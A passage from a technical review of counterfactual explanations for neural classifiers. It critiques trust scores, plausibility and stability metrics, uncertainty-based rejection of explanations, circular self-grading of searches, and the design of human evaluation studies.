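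The score is worse at recognising inputs far from all the data. In the one-dimensional example, with training points at −1 and +1, the input $x=0.2$ is near the boundary. It is 1.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so its score for B is 1.5. The input $x=5$ is off-distribution, but it is 6 from A and 4 from B, so it has the same score.

Delaney and colleagues tested trust scores on the network that often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. Pictures of clothing had significantly lower trust scores than digits. The researchers also used the local outlier factor, a standard method that flags inputs in regions where training data are unusually sparse. The flagged inputs had a mean trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest. Some agreement is expected, since both methods rely on distances to training examples. The comparison between clothing and digits is better evidence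 because the researchers knew which images were clothing without measuring any distances.

They then generated counterfactuals for digits that the network had misclassified. Their second measure of uncertainty was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times (here 100) with random parts switched off and averages the confidences. Counterfactuals from the prototype method had a mean trust score of 0.977, close to that of the flagged outliers, and an average confidence of only 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the nearest real example of another class. For one 5 misclassified as a 3, the prototype counterfactual had a confidence of 0.56 and a trust score of 1.00, compared with 0.99 and 1.18 for the nearest real 5.

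A real training image will look well grounded in the training data. Its distance from itself is zero, which would make the trust score infinite, so the software presumably measures distance to a class differently, perhaps using the second-nearest member. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that real examples usually differ from the original in many more pixels than necessary, and that the method is often impractical when images are poorly aligned or the training set lacks variety.

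### A good average from about ten pictures

A plausibility score can mislead even when the formula is sound. Altmeyer and colleagues compared five methods on LeNet-5, a small image network, using MNIST digits. The search from Schut and colleagues had the best implausibility score, yet in the example shown, where a 3 should become a 5, it was the only method that didn't reach the target. The paper's appendix contains a likely explanation:

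| Method | Reached the target | Implausibility, valid only | Implausibility, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 100% | 0.387 | 0.39 |
| ECCCo+ | 100% | 0.310 | 0.31 |
| REVISE | 85% | 0.301 | 0.30 |
| Schut and colleagues | 1% | 0.289 | 0.34 |
| Wachter | 99% | 0.335 | 0.34 |

The main results average only over valid counterfactuals. With ten runs of 100 digits each, a success rate of 1% leaves about ten pictures to average. These probably came from digits that already resembled the target class, since the search left about 98% of the pixels unchanged. Over all attempts, the method scored the same as Wachter's. Its lead over REVISE was only half the standard deviation between runs.

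The low success rate may be due more to the settings than to the method. The changes added up to 8.9 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 4.5 on the 0 to 1 scale that Schut and colleagues used. Their MNIST counterfactuals changed by 38 on average, so the search in this comparison seems to have stopped far too early. A fairer table would give the success rate beside every other score and compare methods on the inputs where all of them succeed.

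### Stability and agreement

Stability under retraining can mean that an old counterfactual stays valid for a new classifier, or that a new search returns a similar counterfactual. Duell and colleagues measured the first by testing counterfactuals on newly trained networks.

The appendix of Altmeyer and colleagues gives some evidence on the second. On the Give Me Some Credit data, their ensemble of ordinary networks was 75% accurate and their ensemble of joint energy models 74%. With Wachter's search, the changes were similar in size, 1.04 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.90 for the joint energy ensemble, but with ECCCo they averaged 4.24 and 1.10. So two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can have very different counterfactuals, and how different depends on the search. However, these ensembles were trained differently. Repeating the same training with new random weights would show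 how much counterfactuals vary by chance alone.

Whether a counterfactual should stay the same when a classifier is retrained depends on its use. A loan applicant needs one that still works after the bank retrains its software. But someone investigating a particular classifier wants to know what that classifier has learned, so if two equally accurate networks rely on different features, their counterfactuals should differ.

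Small changes to the input are a different matter, because the classifier stays the same. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use a measure of this kind for explanations that rank features by importance. Applied to counterfactuals, with $c(x)$ for the counterfactual of $x$, it would be

$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert c(z)-c(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert z-x\rVert_2}$$

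They estimate the maximum from 30 nearby inputs. For counterfactuals they instead report the distance between $x$ and $c(x)$, and treat a short distance as a sign of robustness. But a counterfactual can be close to the input and still change greatly when the input moves slightly. Suppose the input is at 0, and the target class has real members at −1 and 1.01. The nearest is −1. If the input moves to 0.01, the nearest becomes 1.01, so the counterfactual moves by 2.01. $L$ is therefore at least 201, although the counterfactual is never more than about 1 away from the input.

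Testing a counterfactual on other classifiers shows whether the change works only on the network used in the search. Väth and colleagues used this test to trace recognisable features in an untrained network's counterfactuals to the robust helper. But classifiers trained on the same photographs can share a mistake. All three networks that Boreiko and colleagues tested associated a picture agency's watermark with apples, so all three could classify a counterfactual as an apple because of the watermark, even if the change made it look no more like one.

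### Refusing to explain

It may be best to give no counterfactual when a classifier has learned nothing about similar inputs. Zhu and colleagues propose choosing what to show based on the kind of uncertainty. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the explanation and notifies the user that the model lacks training for this case. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, because the classes overlap near the input, so an example of another class should be close. When both are low, it shows which features mattered most.

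One measure of epistemic uncertainty uses the distance between an input's features and the nearest class centre. The uncertainty is $e^{d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $d^2$ is the average squared difference per feature and $\sigma$ sets the scale. With $\sigma=1$, it is 1 at a class centre, 1.6 at $d=1$ and 90 at $d=3$. With an uncertainty cutoff of 10, a system would explain the first two inputs and reject the third.

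To help users choose the threshold, Zhu and colleagues plot a rejection curve, which shows how many explanations the system would reject at each threshold. On MNIST, as on their tabular data, lowering the threshold rejects more explanations, but this would be true of any score, even a random one. The evidence that the system rejects the right explanations is a single case. The researchers judged that the counterfactual for the most uncertain test digit gave a user no meaningful insight, even though it was a real digit, since their counterfactuals are the nearest training examples of another class.

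A more informative curve would show the quality of the explanations that remain after the system rejects the most uncertain ones. Suppose 10% of all explanations are misleading and the system rejects the most uncertain 20%. If this removes every misleading explanation, the uncertainty estimate is excellent. If 10% of the remaining explanations are still misleading, rejecting by uncertainty is no better than rejecting at random.

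This rule applies to the original input, whereas the search described by Schut and colleagues can return no explanation if the counterfactual never reaches the required confidence. Both checks seem necessary, since a search can start from an ordinary photograph and end up far from the data. The check on the original is easier to trust in one respect, because the photograph hasn't been optimised to make the classifier confident unless someone has tampered with it.

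### Why a search cannot grade its own results

Suppose a search uses an estimate of realism, $s=r+e$, where $r$ is the true realism of a candidate and $e$ the error of the estimate. If both vary independently across candidates, with normal distributions centred on zero, then candidates with a given score have an average realism of

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}\;s$$

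where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $r$ and $e$. If these are equal, a search that finds a candidate with $s=4$ should expect a true realism of only 2. The rest is error, which the search has selected for along with the realism. Grading the candidate with the same estimate gives 4 again, however often anyone repeats it.

A second estimate with independent errors would average 2, the correct value. If its errors had the same variance but a correlation of 0.5 with the first estimate's errors, it would average 3. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably share some errors, so agreement between them is a better check than the original network's confidence but still too lenient.

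ECCCo penalises large conformal prediction sets, and one of the scores Altmeyer and colleagues report is that same penalty. On California housing data with ordinary networks, ECCCo scored 0.09 and Wachter's search 0.16, so ECCCo's counterfactuals look less uncertain. The lower score shows that the optimisation worked, but ECCCo's counterfactuals were also much further from real members of the target class than Wachter's.

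ECCCo-L1, a version the researchers discarded, seems to be another example. It directly minimises the distance to the model's own samples, which is also how unfaithfulness is measured. On the same networks, its unfaithfulness was 1.22, compared with 3.69 for ECCCo, but it was still only 1.24 without the distance penalty. ECCCo without its energy term scored 4.03, even though its counterfactuals matched those of ECCCo-L1 without the penalty on every other reported measure. Such similar counterfactuals can hardly be at such different distances from the same samples, so the researchers may have scored the two versions against different samples. If so, most of the apparent gain comes from how the counterfactuals were scored rather than how they were found.

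Scores based on distance can be circular too. Zhu and colleagues report that inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty have closer counterfactuals. Across ten tabular datasets, the rank correlation between uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 when they estimated uncertainty from each input's nearest neighbours. But an input with neighbours from several classes necessarily has an example of another class nearby, and that example is its counterfactual. With an estimate from a random forest, which doesn't measure distances, eight of the ten correlations were −0.29 or weaker, and two of those eight were positive.

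IM1 is more independent of Schut and colleagues' search, because the search never uses the autoencoders. The autoencoders and the classifier still learn from the same kind of data, so training the autoencoders on a separate half of the data would help. Tests on photographs that no search has altered, like the frown that Jeanneret and colleagues photographed, avoid the problem more completely. Researchers can also create a known right answer by adding a mark to every training image of one class. If the classifier then relies on the mark, its counterfactuals towards that class should contain the mark.

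### What people can judge

Most of the human evidence on these methods, from both machine-learning researchers and eye doctors, concerns how the pictures look. Judges can spot ugly or implausible counterfactuals this way, but not a good-looking picture that misrepresents the classifier, because they never have to say what the classifier would do.

Measuring whether people agree with the classifier more often doesn't solve this. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people were more likely to agree with a model's prediction when they also saw how uncertain it was. But if the prediction is wrong, a good explanation should make people agree less.

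A better test is whether people who have seen counterfactuals can predict the classifier's decisions on new inputs. The CLUE user study was a test of this kind, but CLUE explains uncertainty, not decisions. There is little evidence of this kind for counterfactuals from robust or uncertainty-aware classifiers. Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2021 that user studies would have to confirm their findings, and Stoica and colleagues said the same about theirs in 2025.

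In such a study, the choice of test images limits how much the explanations can improve people's predictions. If the classifier is 95% accurate on those images, someone who ignores the explanations and names the object will predict its answer 95% of the time, so the explanations can add at most five points. If the classifier gets half of the images wrong, the same person scores 50%, and the explanations can add up to 50 points. The watermark would make a good test case, since people who have seen it in counterfactuals for "granny smith" should predict that label more often for a watermarked bell pepper.

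The study also needs a comparison group that sees equally realistic counterfactuals made for a different classifier. If that group predicts just as well, people have learned about apples and peppers in general, or about mistakes both classifiers share, rather than anything specific to the classifier being tested.
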